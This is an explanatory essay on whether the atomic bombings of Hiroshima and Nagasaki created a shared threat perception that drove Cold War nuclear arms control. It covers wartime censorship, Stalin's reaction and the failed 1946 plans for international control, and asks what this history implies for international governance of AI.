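# Hiroshima, Nagasaki and Cold War nuclear cooperation, and whether a shared perception of danger could arise for AI

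## The claim, and what evidence would support it

The United States dropped atomic bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945, and no country has used a nuclear weapon in war since. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union built tens of thousands of nuclear weapons, but they also signed a series of treaties to limit them. Many writers argue that the destruction of the two cities gave both adversaries the same sense of catastrophe, which led them to negotiate. People who write about artificial intelligence (AI) draw a lesson from this account. They argue that because AI has had no comparable catastrophe, rival governments lack the shared fear that an agreement would require.

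### The two bombings

The Hiroshima bomb exploded about 600 metres above the city at 8:15 a.m. on 6 August, and the Nagasaki bomb exploded at 11:02 a.m. on 9 August. Both were fission weapons, which release energy by splitting the nuclei of heavy atoms. Memorial University's *Nuclear Fission Explosions* explains that such a bomb brings together a "critical mass" of uranium or plutonium, enough to sustain a chain reaction. The Hiroshima bomb used a gun mechanism to drive two pieces of enriched uranium together, while the Nagasaki bomb used conventional explosives to squeeze a plutonium core.

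The usual measure of a bomb's yield is the weight of TNT that would release the same energy. Malik (1985), in *The Yields of the Hiroshima and Nagasaki Nuclear Explosions*, put the Hiroshima bomb at 15 kilotons (15,000 tons of TNT) and the Nagasaki bomb at 21, with margins of error of 20 and 10 percent. Kerr, Young and colleagues, in *Bomb Parameters*, later raised the Hiroshima figure to 16 and kept the Nagasaki figure at 21. The Nagasaki figure is more certain because American scientists measured explosions of the same design in New Mexico in July 1945 and twice at Bikini Atoll in 1946, while nobody ever exploded another bomb of the Hiroshima type.

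The number of dead is much less certain. Wellerstein (2020), in *How many people died at Hiroshima and Nagasaki?*, found that published estimates cluster around two totals. American government studies of the 1940s put the total at about 110,000 (70,000 at Hiroshima and 40,000 at Nagasaki). A 1977 re-estimate by Japanese and international scientists put it at about 210,000 (140,000 at Hiroshima and 70,000 at Nagasaki). Almost all the estimates cover only deaths within several months. The totals differ largely because nobody can now establish how many people were in the cities on the mornings of the bombings. The American studies missed commuters, Korean forced labourers and other groups, whom the later scientists tried to count. Stafford Warren, who led the casualty study for the Manhattan Project (the wartime programme that built the bombs), told Congress that his team had brought back only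 guesses. Wellerstein sees no defensible reason for choosing a figure midway between the two totals. He observes that the low total tends to appear in works stressing the need for the bombings and the high one in works about the victims.

The weapons that later threatened American and Soviet cities were hydrogen bombs, or thermonuclear weapons, which use a fission explosion to set off the fusion of light atoms. According to Vaynman and Williams (2005), both countries had developed them by 1953, and they were roughly 1,000 times more powerful than fission weapons, the kind dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki. This complicates the claim, because the bombings that are supposed to have frightened the adversaries were far less destructive than the weapons they went on to negotiate about.

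### A strong form and a weak form

Klyman and Piliero's *AI and the A-bomb* (2024) states the strong form of the claim, that nuclear governance was "a response to the nuclear annihilation of Hiroshima and Nagasaki." In this form, the destruction drove the Cold War adversaries to arms control, meaning agreed limits between rivals on making, testing, deploying or using weapons, including measures to prevent accidental war.

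In the weak form of the claim, the bombings made the use of nuclear weapons abhorrent, but later dangers, such as the hydrogen bomb and the crises of the following decades, drove the agreements. On this view, the bombings left a non-use norm, the expectation that nuclear weapons are not for use in war. The moral form of this norm is called the "nuclear taboo". For a new technology, the strong form implies that a catastrophe can lead rivals to reach agreements, whereas if only the weak form is true, a catastrophe may produce lasting revulsion but no treaty.

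Writers do not always make clear which form they mean. Afina and Lewis (2023), in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, name a deep fear of nuclear war as a key motive both for the arms control treaties and for the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the body founded in 1957 to promote peaceful nuclear technology and prevent its diversion to weapons. This is compatible with either form, because a government can fear a future nuclear war because it remembers Hiroshima or because it knows how many missiles the other side has.

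Röhrlich, a historian of the IAEA, rejects the strong form of the claim in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, at least for the spread of weapons to new countries. Röhrlich calls it "too simple" to suppose that the shock of 1945 convinced world leaders to stop proliferation. Several leading figures of the early nuclear age thought they could not stop it, and the first international nuclear authority took more than a decade to build. President Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" speech of December 1953, which proposed that authority, also had aims that had little to do with shock: to legitimize nuclear technology despite its risks, to turn public attention from the military atom to the peaceful one, and to secure American leadership in the new order.

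At least four other explanations compete with the claim:

- Mutual vulnerability: each side could destroy the other even after being struck first, so that neither could win a nuclear war or gain much from a larger arsenal.
- Cost: the weapons were expensive, and limits saved money.
- Competitive advantage: each side sought terms that would hold back its rival, or third countries, more than itself.
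- Domestic politics: leaders wanted agreements because voters, legislators or protest movements did.

Mutual vulnerability is the hardest of these to separate from the claim, because it also works through fear. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reports an argument by Boudreaux and colleagues at the research institute RAND that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and saw a common interest in keeping the bomb from others. But their arsenals could have made them vulnerable even if no city had been bombed, and test explosions in deserts and on Pacific atolls would have shown both governments what the weapons did. The claim about Hiroshima also requires that the experience of 1945 changed how leaders judged their vulnerability.

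### Five links

The step from a ruined city to a signed treaty is long, and it helps to break it up. For the strong form to hold in a given case, five things must be true:

1. A destructive event happens.
2. Leaders and publics learn of it, in enough detail to grasp what it was.
3. Each side judges that the same danger could gravely harm it.
4. Each side believes that the other judges so too.
5. The two sides agree on limits, and do so because of what they have come to believe.

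A shared threat perception requires each side to see itself as exposed to the danger and to believe that the other side does too. If two governments are privately terrified of nuclear war but each thinks the other is not, neither will expect restraint from its rival, and each will have a reason to keep arming. Expert communities, meaning specialists in several countries who share an understanding of a problem and carry it to their governments, can help because they give each side some evidence of what the other knows and fears.

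People can also know about an event without believing that they are in danger themselves. In August 1945 only the United States had the bomb, so Americans could be horrified by Hiroshima without concluding that Chicago was next, at least not soon. Until the Soviet Union first tested a bomb in 1949, only one side faced the danger, and Soviet leaders may have concluded from the bombings mainly that they needed a bomb of their own.

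Even if every earlier step has succeeded, two frightened governments may fail to reach an agreement because they find no terms that leave both of them safer, or no adequate verification, the means by which each side checks that the other keeps an agreement. The lack of a treaty therefore does not prove that the governments were unafraid. Nor can we infer from a treaty that fear produced it, since any of the rival explanations could explain it instead.

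### What would count as evidence

Timing is the easiest to check. In a survey of nuclear inventories since 1945, Kristensen and Norris calculate that the United States and the Soviet Union (later Russia) built about 97 percent of the world's warheads, so world totals are a fair guide to what the two adversaries were doing.

*Global nuclear weapons inventories, 1945–2013* (Kristensen and Norris, 2013) estimates that about 125,000 nuclear weapons had ever been built. The yearly totals below, up to 1963, come from *Global Nuclear Stockpiles, 1945-2009*, a table on the website of CNDP India, a disarmament group. L'Orient Today's *Monitor sees concerning rise in deployed nuclear weapons* (2026) gives the peak as more than 70,000 in the mid-1980s. The 2026 figure comes from *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026).

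| Year | Warheads in the world | Events and main agreements |
|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 6 | Bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki |
| 1946 | 11 | American plan for international control; no agreement |
| 1949 | 236 | First Soviet atomic test |
| 1953 | 1,557 | Hydrogen bombs on both sides; "Atoms for Peace" speech |
| 1957 | 7,124 | Founding of the IAEA |
| 1962 | 30,914 | Cuban missile crisis |
| 1963 | 33,977 | Limited Test Ban Treaty |
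| 1968–1972 | between the 1963 total and the peak | Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968); first missile limits, SALT I and the ABM Treaty (1972) |
| 1986 | about 70,000 | Peak of the world total |
| 1987–2010 | falling | INF Treaty (1987); START I (1991); New START (2010) |
| 2026 | 12,187 | Expiry of New START in February |

These are estimates because governments keep the exact numbers secret, and different series do not always count the same things. For example, Our World in Data's *Estimated share of nuclear warhead stockpiles* (2026) counts retired warheads in the global total but not in the country totals. Kristensen and Korda estimate that about 9,745 of the 12,187 warheads in the last row are in military stockpiles for potential use.

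A simple version of the strong form fails however the counting is refined. The first test ban came eighteen years after Hiroshima, and the world total of nuclear weapons grew more than five-thousandfold in between. The first big attempt at agreement, a 1946 plan for a world body that would own or manage all dangerous nuclear activity, failed. After the test ban, the total roughly doubled again before it fell. Exchange Monitor's *Morning Briefing* (2026) reported that New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals, had since lapsed without a replacement.

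The bombings cannot, by themselves, explain why governments reached agreements in some years after 1945 and not in others, because the bombings were a fixed fact throughout. A defender of the claim can reply that without Hiroshima, the later crises would not have frightened anyone enough to bring about agreements. That may be right, but it is close to the weak form of the claim, and dates alone cannot test it.

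Public speeches about the horror of nuclear war are poor evidence of motive, because leaders had other reasons to give them, as the history of "Atoms for Peace" suggests. Private minutes, diaries and memoranda are better, especially where officials explain to one another why they want a treaty. The strong form of the claim gains support if those officials dwell on Hiroshima, and loses it if they dwell on fallout, budgets or the balance of missiles. Historians need documents from both Washington and Moscow, because American ones can show what Americans believed about Soviet fears but not what Soviet leaders feared.

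The remaining kind of evidence is comparison with other dangers. We cannot observe a 1945 in which the bombs were never dropped, and Hatz notes that scholars who draw lessons from the period acknowledge the problem of having a single case. Looking at other dangers partly makes up for this. Agreements between rivals over something that had not yet killed many people would show that a catastrophe is not necessary for agreement, while catastrophes that produced no agreement would show that it is not sufficient.

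### The claim applied to AI

Chesterman (2021), in *Weapons of Mass Disruption*, applies the claim to AI. Chesterman, a law professor in Singapore, proposes an international AI agency modelled on the IAEA. He thinks the biggest difference between the two situations is that people were still feeling the effects of the bombings when Eisenhower addressed the United Nations in 1953, whereas AI in 2021 posed no such threat and there was no "comparably visceral evidence of its destructive power." Without that threat, he expected meaningful global regulation to be difficult. He adds that, partly because governments negotiated the UN Charter while bombs were still falling, the Security Council has powers that its predecessor in the League of Nations lacked.

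However, Chesterman's own example does not isolate the effect of Hiroshima. In that speech, Eisenhower warned that the secret of the bomb had spread, that the Soviet Union had tested its own devices and that others would probably follow. He was arguing from growing exposure to the bomb as much as from the memory of its destruction.

In *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?*, Wasil (2024) argues that wartime use made the risks of atomic weapons "clear and salient", whereas credible experts worry about advanced AI but there is still much debate about whether, when and how the threats would materialize. Hatz, reviewing 43 works that draw on nuclear history for AI, lists this contrast among the standard objections to an IAEA for AI, citing Chesterman, Wasil and Bodini (2024). Hatz contrasts the lack of international consensus on AI risks with the "unified response" to Hiroshima. That description fits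 poorly with the Soviet rejection of the 1946 plan, which the same review recounts.

The lack of an event like Hiroshima and the lack of consensus about AI's dangers are separate complaints. If only consensus is missing, it might come from research, testing and talks between governments. It might also come from a warning event, which is a harmful or alarming incident, short of catastrophe, that could change what governments believe about a danger. If agreement requires mass death, none of these will be enough. The pessimistic conclusion about AI therefore depends on catastrophe being necessary for agreement. The nuclear case cannot establish this on its own, even if Hiroshima did lead to every treaty in the table.

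Chesterman has since moved closer to the hopeful reading. In *We can't wait for an AI crisis before taking action*, Chesterman and Hall (2026) call the risks of AI "no longer speculative", citing, among other things, its emerging cyber capabilities and newly revealed security vulnerabilities around the world. They want governments to begin building an international agency before a disaster, and they see existing public concern as something to use before it fades. Their proposal would start with a coalition of willing states, without waiting for the United States and China. This is a way to begin building institutions, but it leaves open whether the two leading AI powers would accept mutual limits before seeing the harm.

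## How the destruction became known, and to whom, 1945–1953

Hiroshima could have frightened rival governments into agreement only if people in those countries first learned what had happened there and then saw it as a danger to themselves. News of the bomb spread around the world within a day, but information about what it did to human bodies spread much more slowly, and censors and officials in three countries held it back.

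### What Americans learned

Americans got the official version first. The White House released President Truman's announcement at 11 a.m. on 6 August 1945, while he was still at sea on the way home from Europe (*Truman Reports, "It is an Atomic Bomb"*, Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2006). The War Department had written the text, the *White House Press Release on Hiroshima* (1945), and submitted it on 30 July. Truman's *Statement Announcing the Use of the Atomic Bomb on Hiroshima* (1945) described the city as "an important Japanese Army base" and the bomb as a "revolutionary increase in destruction" that would supplement the growing power of American forces.

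In a Gallup poll in August 1945, 85 percent favoured using the bomb on Japanese cities and 10 percent were against it. Gallup (2005) dates the poll to 10–15 August, while a Gallup retrospective dates it to 24–29 August and gives the same dates for a finding that 69 percent thought the development of the bomb a good thing and 17 percent a bad one. In either case, people answered just as the war ended, which probably raised approval. Newspapers were even more favourable. American Heritage reports that only 1.7 percent of 595 editorials in 1945 opposed the use of the bomb.

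Officials resisted reports of radiation more than any other part of the story. *Roots of Nuclearism* (Hook, 1988) describes how the Australian reporter Wilfred Burchett reached Hiroshima on 3 September without the American occupation authorities knowing. Two days later, London's *Daily Express* ran his dispatch on its front page, reporting that people who had escaped uninjured were losing their hair, bleeding and dying. Brigadier-General Thomas Farrell, deputy chief of the Manhattan Project, told Burchett that these reports were Japanese propaganda.

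Farrell then visited the city. The Japanese daily *Asahi Shimbun* reported his view that "something so horrible should never be used again." The *New York Times* omitted that remark and reported his denial that any dangerous radioactivity lingered in the ruins. Some of the official ignorance was real. Norman Ramsey, who led the group at Los Alamos responsible for delivering the bomb, recalled long afterwards that planners had expected the blast to kill anyone close enough to suffer radiation injury. But this does not excuse the blanket denials, because scientists at Los Alamos knew that radiation could kill. One of them, Harry Daghlian, was dying of it that September after a laboratory accident.

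The Strategic Bombing Survey, a U.S. government study of the air war, gave the first full public account in *The Effects of Atomic Bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki*, dated 30 June 1946. The Survey's *The Destruction at Hiroshima and Nagasaki* gives the much-quoted estimate that doing the same damage to Hiroshima with ordinary weapons would have taken 220 B-29 bombers carrying 2,100 tons of bombs, over half of them incendiaries. Nagasaki would have taken 125 B-29s and 1,200 tons. The estimate assumed the weather and visibility of the actual attacks and the average accuracy of the last three months of the war. The 2,100 tons is only about a seventh of the Hiroshima bomb's yield in TNT, partly because many small bombs spread over a city waste less of their force than one huge explosion.

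On 31 August 1946 *The New Yorker* gave its whole issue to John Hersey's "Hiroshima", which followed six survivors through the bombing and the days after it. All 300,000 copies sold out, according to the BBC's *How John Hersey's Hiroshima revealed the horror of the bomb*, and the Book of the Month Club sent its subscribers a free edition. About fifty American newspapers serialised the article and the ABC network broadcast it in four parts, according to Aphelis. Blume (2026) argues that the government hid the magnitude of the event until Hersey wrote. This is too strong a claim about the physical destruction, which the Survey had described two months earlier, but it is fairer about the victims. The National WWII Museum's *The Legacy of John Hersey's "Hiroshima"* calls the article the first human account of the attack for most Americans.

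Henry Stimson, the former secretary of war, defended the bombing in *Harper's Magazine* in February 1947. "This deliberate, premeditated destruction was our least abhorrent choice," he wrote.

### What the Japanese were allowed to read

Hook divides the Japanese coverage into three periods. In the first, from 7 to 14 August, Japan's own censors played down the damage. The physicist Nishina Yoshio told the prime minister's office on 8 August that tens of thousands were dead and that the weapon was an atomic bomb. Over the next few days, the military still advised people to wear white underwear and gloves and to trust in air-raid shelters.

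Censorship then almost ceased for about a month. The newspaper *Asahi* printed photographs of the ruined cities, eyewitness accounts and a Tokyo surgeon's explanation that radiation was killing people who had seemed unhurt. It carried news of the bomb on 40 of the 43 days up to 18 September.

The occupation's Press Code, announced on 19 September, ended this. Chugoku Shimbun (2024), the Hiroshima newspaper, notes that the authorities also banned reporting on the censorship, so readers could not tell what was missing. It also shows, from changes in the censors' guidelines, that they worried particularly about coverage of long-term health effects. *Asahi* ran more than a hundred items on the bomb in the six weeks before the Code and 99 in the ten and a half months after it. Two-thirds of the later items were dispatches from abroad, and criticism of the bombing disappeared.

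Survivors waited years to publish. Nagai Takashi's *The Bells of Nagasaki* came out in 1949, after a two-year delay, and only with "The Sack of Manila", an American account of Japanese atrocities in the Philippines, appended. Shoda Shinoe, a Hiroshima survivor, had her poems printed secretly in 1947, according to the No More Hiroshima & Nagasaki Museum. Although doctors were still treating illnesses they had never seen before, the occupation cleared no Japanese scientific manuscripts on the bomb's effects until January 1949. Some information still got past the censors. Monica Braw, whose research Hook draws on, found the censorship inefficient and inconsistent.

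Hook dates the end of the Press Code to 31 October 1949, but the most graphic photographs appeared only after the occupation ended in 1952. Romei (2020), in *The Soviet Union and the Atomic Bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki*, dates their first publication in Japan to the 6 August 1952 issue of the magazine *Asahi Graph*. Chugoku Shimbun reports that *Life* published Hiroshima photographs in the United States that September.

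### What Moscow knew

Soviet observers reached the cities within days of the bombings, before American experts did, according to The Japan Times (2015). Romei identifies them as military intelligence officers. A second group from the Tokyo embassy, made up of a journalist, a former acting military attaché and a naval employee, arrived in Hiroshima on 14 September. Their report, *Atomic Bomb* (1945, Wilson Center Digital Archive), describes a scorched plain with 15 to 20 concrete skeletons still standing. They visited a hospital and recorded burns, hair loss and collapsing white blood cell counts. They also accused the Japanese press of exaggerating to justify the surrender, and an American naval doctor who travelled back to Tokyo with them agreed that the Japanese were exaggerating.

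Foreign Minister Vyacheslav Molotov circulated the report to Stalin and other leaders on 22 November. Romei thinks it was meant to play down the bomb, and points out that an unknown reader mostly marked passages about damage to buildings and signs of returning life. The marks are not quite as one-sided as Romei suggests, since the reader also marked the sentence saying that everything living within a kilometre had died. The Soviet ambassador, Yakov Malik, had attached translations of the most important Japanese articles. Hook's reading of *Asahi* shows that the Japanese press had carried much detail by then, although Romei doubts it. Stalin's circle thus had a fairly full description by the end of 1945.

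Ordinary Soviet citizens had much less information, because their government did its best to conceal the importance of the bombings. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, quote an American warning from the period that this gap was itself dangerous, because people in democracies would understand the horrors of a future war while people in police states remained unaware of them.

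The main guide to Stalin's own reaction is the historian David Holloway, who wrote *Stalin and the Bomb* and discussed the evidence in the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018). Two documents from the time supplement the interview. The Open University's *How did the USSR react to the bombing of Hiroshima?* reproduces the American record of a talk between Stalin and Ambassador Averell Harriman. Kurchatov, who led the Soviet bomb project, recorded a meeting with Stalin about it in *Notes on the discussion* (1946).

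| Date | What Stalin reportedly said or did | Who recorded it | How far to trust it |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 1945, when Truman mentioned a new weapon at Potsdam | Nodded; or said "thank you"; or hoped the Americans would use it on Japan | His interpreter; the British foreign secretary, Anthony Eden; Truman | Little, since the three witnesses disagree |
| July 1945, in private | Said that the Soviet project must speed up, or the Americans would use the bomb to shape the peace | Memoirs of Molotov, Georgy Zhukov and Andrei Gromyko | Somewhat: they agree in substance, but they spoke or wrote decades later |
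| 8 August 1945 | Told Harriman that the bomb might give the Japanese a pretext to surrender, and that Soviet scientists had tried to make one and failed | American record of the meeting | Good for his words, poor for his beliefs, since he was hiding an active project |
| 20 August 1945 | Signed a decree making the bomb a crash programme | The decree | Very good |
| January 1946 | Told Kurchatov to work on a "Russian scale" and spare no expense | Kurchatov's notes | Good |
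| 1946 | Told the journalist Alexander Werth that atomic bombs frighten people with weak nerves | Press interview | Good for his words, but he was performing for the West |

The History Reader's *How Much Did Stalin Know?* shows that James Byrnes, the American secretary of state, explained Stalin's silence at Potsdam somewhat differently in two successive memoirs. A Russian historian who had been a junior official at the conference claimed to have overheard Stalin order the project to accelerate, but a reviewer in The New York Review of Books gives the claim little weight because the historian's book contains many serious errors.

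Stalin's actions are better evidence than people's memories of what he said. In May 1945 the project's leaders had asked for about 400 more staff at Kurchatov's laboratory. By 1951 the project employed more than 600,000 people, in a country that had lost 26 or 27 million in the war. Soviet spies had been reporting on the Anglo-American work since 1941, but the full-scale programme began only after the two cities had been destroyed, according to the Carnegie Corporation of New York's (1995) summary of Holloway's findings. So the bombing changed Stalin's mind about how much he needed the weapon. He had signed the decree three months before the embassy report on the victims reached him.

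Holloway believes that Stalin took the bombing as a move against the Soviet Union, meant to intimidate it in the post-war settlement. He says in American Experience's *Soviet Reactions to Hiroshima* that Stalin responded by becoming more difficult to deal with, because any concession would show that the pressure was working.

### Three ways to read the bombings

Most Americans in 1945 thought of the bomb as the weapon that had won the war. Truman's announcement and Stimson's article encouraged this view, and Stalin shared a version of it, believing that a state with the bomb could impose its terms on a state without it. People could hold this view and still regret the deaths. On 14 August, before news of Japan's surrender reached Washington, a British diplomat reported Truman saying "sadly" that he had no alternative but to order a bomb dropped on Tokyo. The diplomat wrote on the day of the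 conversation, so his telegram is better evidence of Truman's mood than any memoir. The National Security Archive (2017), which published it, notes that no further bomb would have been ready for another week.

Others saw the atomic bomb as a more efficient form of ordinary bombing. Japan's wartime authorities went furthest, telling people that sturdy buildings and long sleeves would keep them safe. The Survey's comparison with a fleet of 220 bombers can be read the same way, because the American air force already had such a fleet. Its report also included sections on shelters and on dispersing cities and industry, which are defences against a very powerful version of an ordinary bomb. The Survey was not complacent, however, and recorded "uncontrolled terror" among the survivors.

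The idea that the bomb threatened civilisation appeared within days of its first use. Emperor Hirohito's surrender announcement warned that continuing the war could destroy "all human civilization", though Hook suspects that this was partly an excuse for losing. The idea's most determined advocates were the scientists who had built the bomb. By the end of 1945 they had formed groups to press for international control, and about thirty of them went to Washington that autumn to lobby, give interviews and make speeches. Their 1946 collection of essays, *One World or None*, was named for the choice they thought humanity faced. Zaidi and Dafoe credit them with great public authority and with much of the content of the 1946 American plan for international control. But Truman called J. Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime head of Los Alamos, a "cry-baby scientist", and the diplomat George Kennan thought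 the movement politically naive.

The scientists had reached this view before Hiroshima, by working out the danger from the physics. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr took his fears of an arms race to Churchill and Roosevelt in 1944, and in June 1945 a group of Manhattan Project scientists under James Franck warned against an unannounced atomic attack on Japan. After the bombing, the scientists had an audience, and that audience could picture the danger they described.

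Polls show how far the audience followed them. In September 1945, according to Zaidi and Dafoe, about 90 percent of Americans thought other countries would soon have the bomb, yet about 70 percent did not want to share the secret. The next month, 67 percent wanted the great powers to agree never to use atomic bombs in war, but only 17 percent supported international control through the UN Security Council. When a poll that October asked about the country's most important problem in the coming year, the top answers were jobs (42 percent) and strikes (32 percent), while 2 percent named controlling the atomic bomb (Jackson 1946, *The Quarter's Polls*). That figure was low partly because the question covered only the coming year, and nobody had reason to expect a Soviet attack by 1946.

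The second link in the chain therefore holds reasonably well for American readers and for the leaders in both capitals, but not for the Soviet public. The third is much weaker. Americans knew in the abstract that their monopoly would end, but few saw this as an urgent danger to themselves. Stalin expected another great war in perhaps twenty or thirty years and did not believe that the United States was about to attack. In Holloway's account, Stalin feared in 1945 that the Americans would use the bomb to extract concessions, and he sought a Soviet bomb to counter this.

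## The failed plan for international control, 1945–1949

Horror at the atomic bombings was not enough to make the United States and the Soviet Union agree on international control in 1946. Hiroshima and Nagasaki were still in ruins, only the United States had the bomb, and its government proposed handing the dangerous part of the atomic industry to an international body, but the talks had failed by the end of the year.

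### From Bohr's appeals to an American plan

Scientists were calling for international control before anyone had built a bomb. Bohr met Churchill in May 1944 and Roosevelt that August, and urged both to tell the Soviet Union about the Manhattan Project and open talks. His memorandum to Roosevelt called for a full exchange of information and some "guarantee of common security" but, as Zaidi and Dafoe point out, did not explain how to check compliance or dispose of weapons. Bohr thought he had impressed Roosevelt, but Roosevelt came to see him mainly as a possible security risk, and Churchill remarked that Bohr was "very near the edge of mortal crimes."

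Some officials reached similar conclusions. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who ran much of America's wartime science, advised in September 1944 that the American and British lead would last three or four years at most. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, they thought only international agreements could prevent secret research and surprise attacks. Stimson, who was still secretary of war, took longer. In December 1944 he wanted political concessions from Moscow, such as a more liberal government, in return for atomic information. By September 1945 he wanted a direct bargain in which the Soviet Union would not develop atomic weapons, and the West would share peaceful technology and agree not to use its bombs. He is perhaps the best American example of what the strong form of the claim predicts, since he had become more worried about the bomb. But he was also about to retire,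 and Zaidi and Dafoe suspect that this made it easier for him to propose something bold.

In November 1945 the leaders of the United States, Britain and Canada publicly called for international control. They argued that the bomb's destructiveness was unprecedented, that there was no adequate defence against it, and that no country could keep a monopoly on it. The following month the Soviet Union agreed to create a United Nations Atomic Energy Commission, which the General Assembly set up in January 1946.

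The American delegate would need a plan to put before the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission. Secretary of State Byrnes appointed a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson, which gave the work to five consultants. Their chairman was David Lilienthal, head of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a government power and development agency. Oppenheimer taught the others the physics and did most of the drafting. The State Department published the result, known as the Acheson–Lilienthal report, in March 1946.

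### How the authority would have worked

*A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946) rejected the obvious scheme, a treaty banning atomic weapons with inspectors to enforce it. Most of the steps in making fuel for a power station and explosive for a bomb are the same, so inspectors would have to work out what a country intended to do with a lawful plant. A single diffusion plant, a type of factory that enriches uranium, would need about 300 inspectors. They would have to question staff of every rank and keep track of where scientists worked. They would not know how to look for a factory that used a principle they had never heard of, and few able people would want the job. Mere suspicion that others were cheating would also give each country a motive to cheat.

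The consultants proposed to transfer the dangerous work from individual nations to an Atomic Development Authority under the UN, which would own or lease the world's useful deposits of uranium and thorium. Uranium mattered most because it is the only natural substance that can sustain a chain reaction. A country could also use thorium to make bomb material, but only if it had enough uranium to start with. The consultants believed that rich ores occurred only in special geological conditions, which would limit the area the Authority had to watch.

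The Authority alone would mine and refine uranium, enrich it, run the reactors that made plutonium, and study atomic explosives. Countries and companies would be allowed to do work that could not lead to a bomb, such as using radioactive tracers in medicine or running small research reactors under licence. Countries could also run power reactors, a borderline case, using "denatured" fuel, to which the Authority had added another isotope (a variant of the same element) to make it unsuitable as an explosive. Producing this fuel would also generate electricity, so about half of all atomic power would come from the Authority's own plants.

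This division was meant to make cheating easy to recognise. Under the proposed rules, opening a uranium mine would itself be an offence, so nobody would need to prove that the owner meant to use the ore for weapons.

A country could still seize the Authority's plants on its own territory, and the consultants did not think the Authority could defend them. They wanted to spread plants and stockpiles among countries in a "strategic balance", so that a seizure would alert everyone else and the other powers would have similar plants within their own borders. In *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, transcribed online by Famous Trials, the consultants estimated that other countries would have a year or more of warning before the offender had enough bombs to affect the outcome of a war. If a country diverted the denatured fuel from a power reactor, it might need two or three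 years to make a small number of weapons. The plan would give other countries time to respond, though it could not make atomic war impossible.

Denaturing was the plan's weakest technical point. Barnard and colleagues admitted that a country could remove the added isotope with great effort. Leslie Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project, and several scientists criticised the report for relying on denaturing, which never proved practical. Barnard and colleagues were also wrong to think that fusion on earth was out of reach for the foreseeable future, since the United States tested a hydrogen bomb in 1952. That mistake would have mattered less, because a hydrogen bomb contains a fission bomb, which the plan's control of uranium would still have covered.

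### Baruch's changes and the Soviet reply

Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Congress and conservatives trusted, to represent the United States on the Commission. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for the consultants and rewrote their plan. He presented his version on 14 June 1946, telling the delegates they had to choose "between the quick and the dead" (the living and the dead). A week later, The Spectator (1946) asked for "a truce to great speeches" and a close study of the facts. It was writing ten months after what it called "the first shock of horror".

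Baruch kept the Authority but left more of the mining and refining to private companies. His main change was to demand "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for violators, with no veto to protect them (text of his speech in Atomic Archive, *The Baruch Plan*, 1946). Under the UN Charter, any of the five permanent members of the Security Council could block such a penalty. Baruch argued that there would be no time for debate, because a country that seized a plant might have a bomb within 12 months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret. This is compatible with the consultants' estimate of a year, which was for a militarily useful number of bombs rather than a first one. They had offered the year as reassurance, but Baruch treated it as a reason for haste.

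Critics such as Acheson and the columnist Walter Lippmann thought the veto hardly mattered, because if a great power broke the treaty, the others would be free to act, and even to go to war, whatever happened in the Security Council. But Baruch had stressed the issue so much in public that he could not easily compromise on it.

The order of the steps was a more serious obstacle. The Authority would start by surveying the world's uranium and thorium, including the Soviet Union's. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only after the system was working and penalties were in place. Henry Wallace, the secretary of commerce, complained that the Soviet Union held only two cards, the state of its research and the size of its ore deposits, and that the United States was asking to see both before deciding whether to continue the game.

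Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, answered on 19 June with a proposal that reversed the order. Countries would first agree never to make or use atomic weapons and would destroy existing ones within three months of the treaty taking effect. Two committees under the Security Council would then organise the exchange of information and supervise compliance. The United Nations' *Draft international convention to prohibit the production and employment of weapons* (1946) is the three-page text of his treaty.

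Gromyko's draft left penalties to each country's own laws. In July, according to N.Z. Press Association's *Atomic Energy Control*, he told a closed meeting that the Security Council would also act against violators. But because he insisted on keeping the veto, the Soviet Union could have blocked any action against itself. He also said the importance of inspection was greatly exaggerated.

| | Acheson–Lilienthal (March 1946) | Baruch (June 1946) | Gromyko (June 1946) |
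|---|---|---|---|
| Main method | A world body owns and runs dangerous activities | The same, with more room for private companies | A ban on making and using atomic weapons |
| First step | Control of raw materials | Survey of raw materials | Destruction of existing bombs |
| When the United States gives up its bombs | At a stage to be negotiated | After controls and penalties are working | Within three months |
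| Response to violations | Other countries receive a warning and can react | Swift punishment without a veto | National penalties; the veto applies to Security Council action |

The Commission approved the essentials of the American plan on 30 December 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, according to a declassified US government summary published by ICAAD. The abstention amounted to a veto, because the plan still had to go to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union could block it. The US Energy Department's history in OSTI's *international control* reports that the Soviet Union objected because the plan did not prohibit the bomb. A news story reproduced in Columbia Journalism School's *1946* explained that the Commission's report did provide for a ban, but only as part of a wider control treaty. The two sides still disagreed about whether the ban or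 the controls should come first.

Token debate continued into 1948. In August 1949 the Soviet Union tested its first bomb, which surprised most American planners. Groves had usually said the Soviets would need twenty years, while Bush and Conant's 1944 forecast was about a year too short.

### Why the plan failed

Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined", meaning that several causes were each enough to bring it about. The best supported is that Stalin wanted a bomb. He had ordered a crash programme in August 1945, and historians doubt that he would have accepted any international control. Forty years later Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would not have given up the weapon. This testimony is late and comes from someone defending a long career, but the scale of the Soviet project supports it. The Soviet papers in the University of Maryland Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for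 International Control of Atomic Energy* show that Stalin and Molotov followed the talks closely without necessarily believing that an agreement was possible or desirable. They still used the talks to create bad publicity for the United States and to look for clues about its programme.

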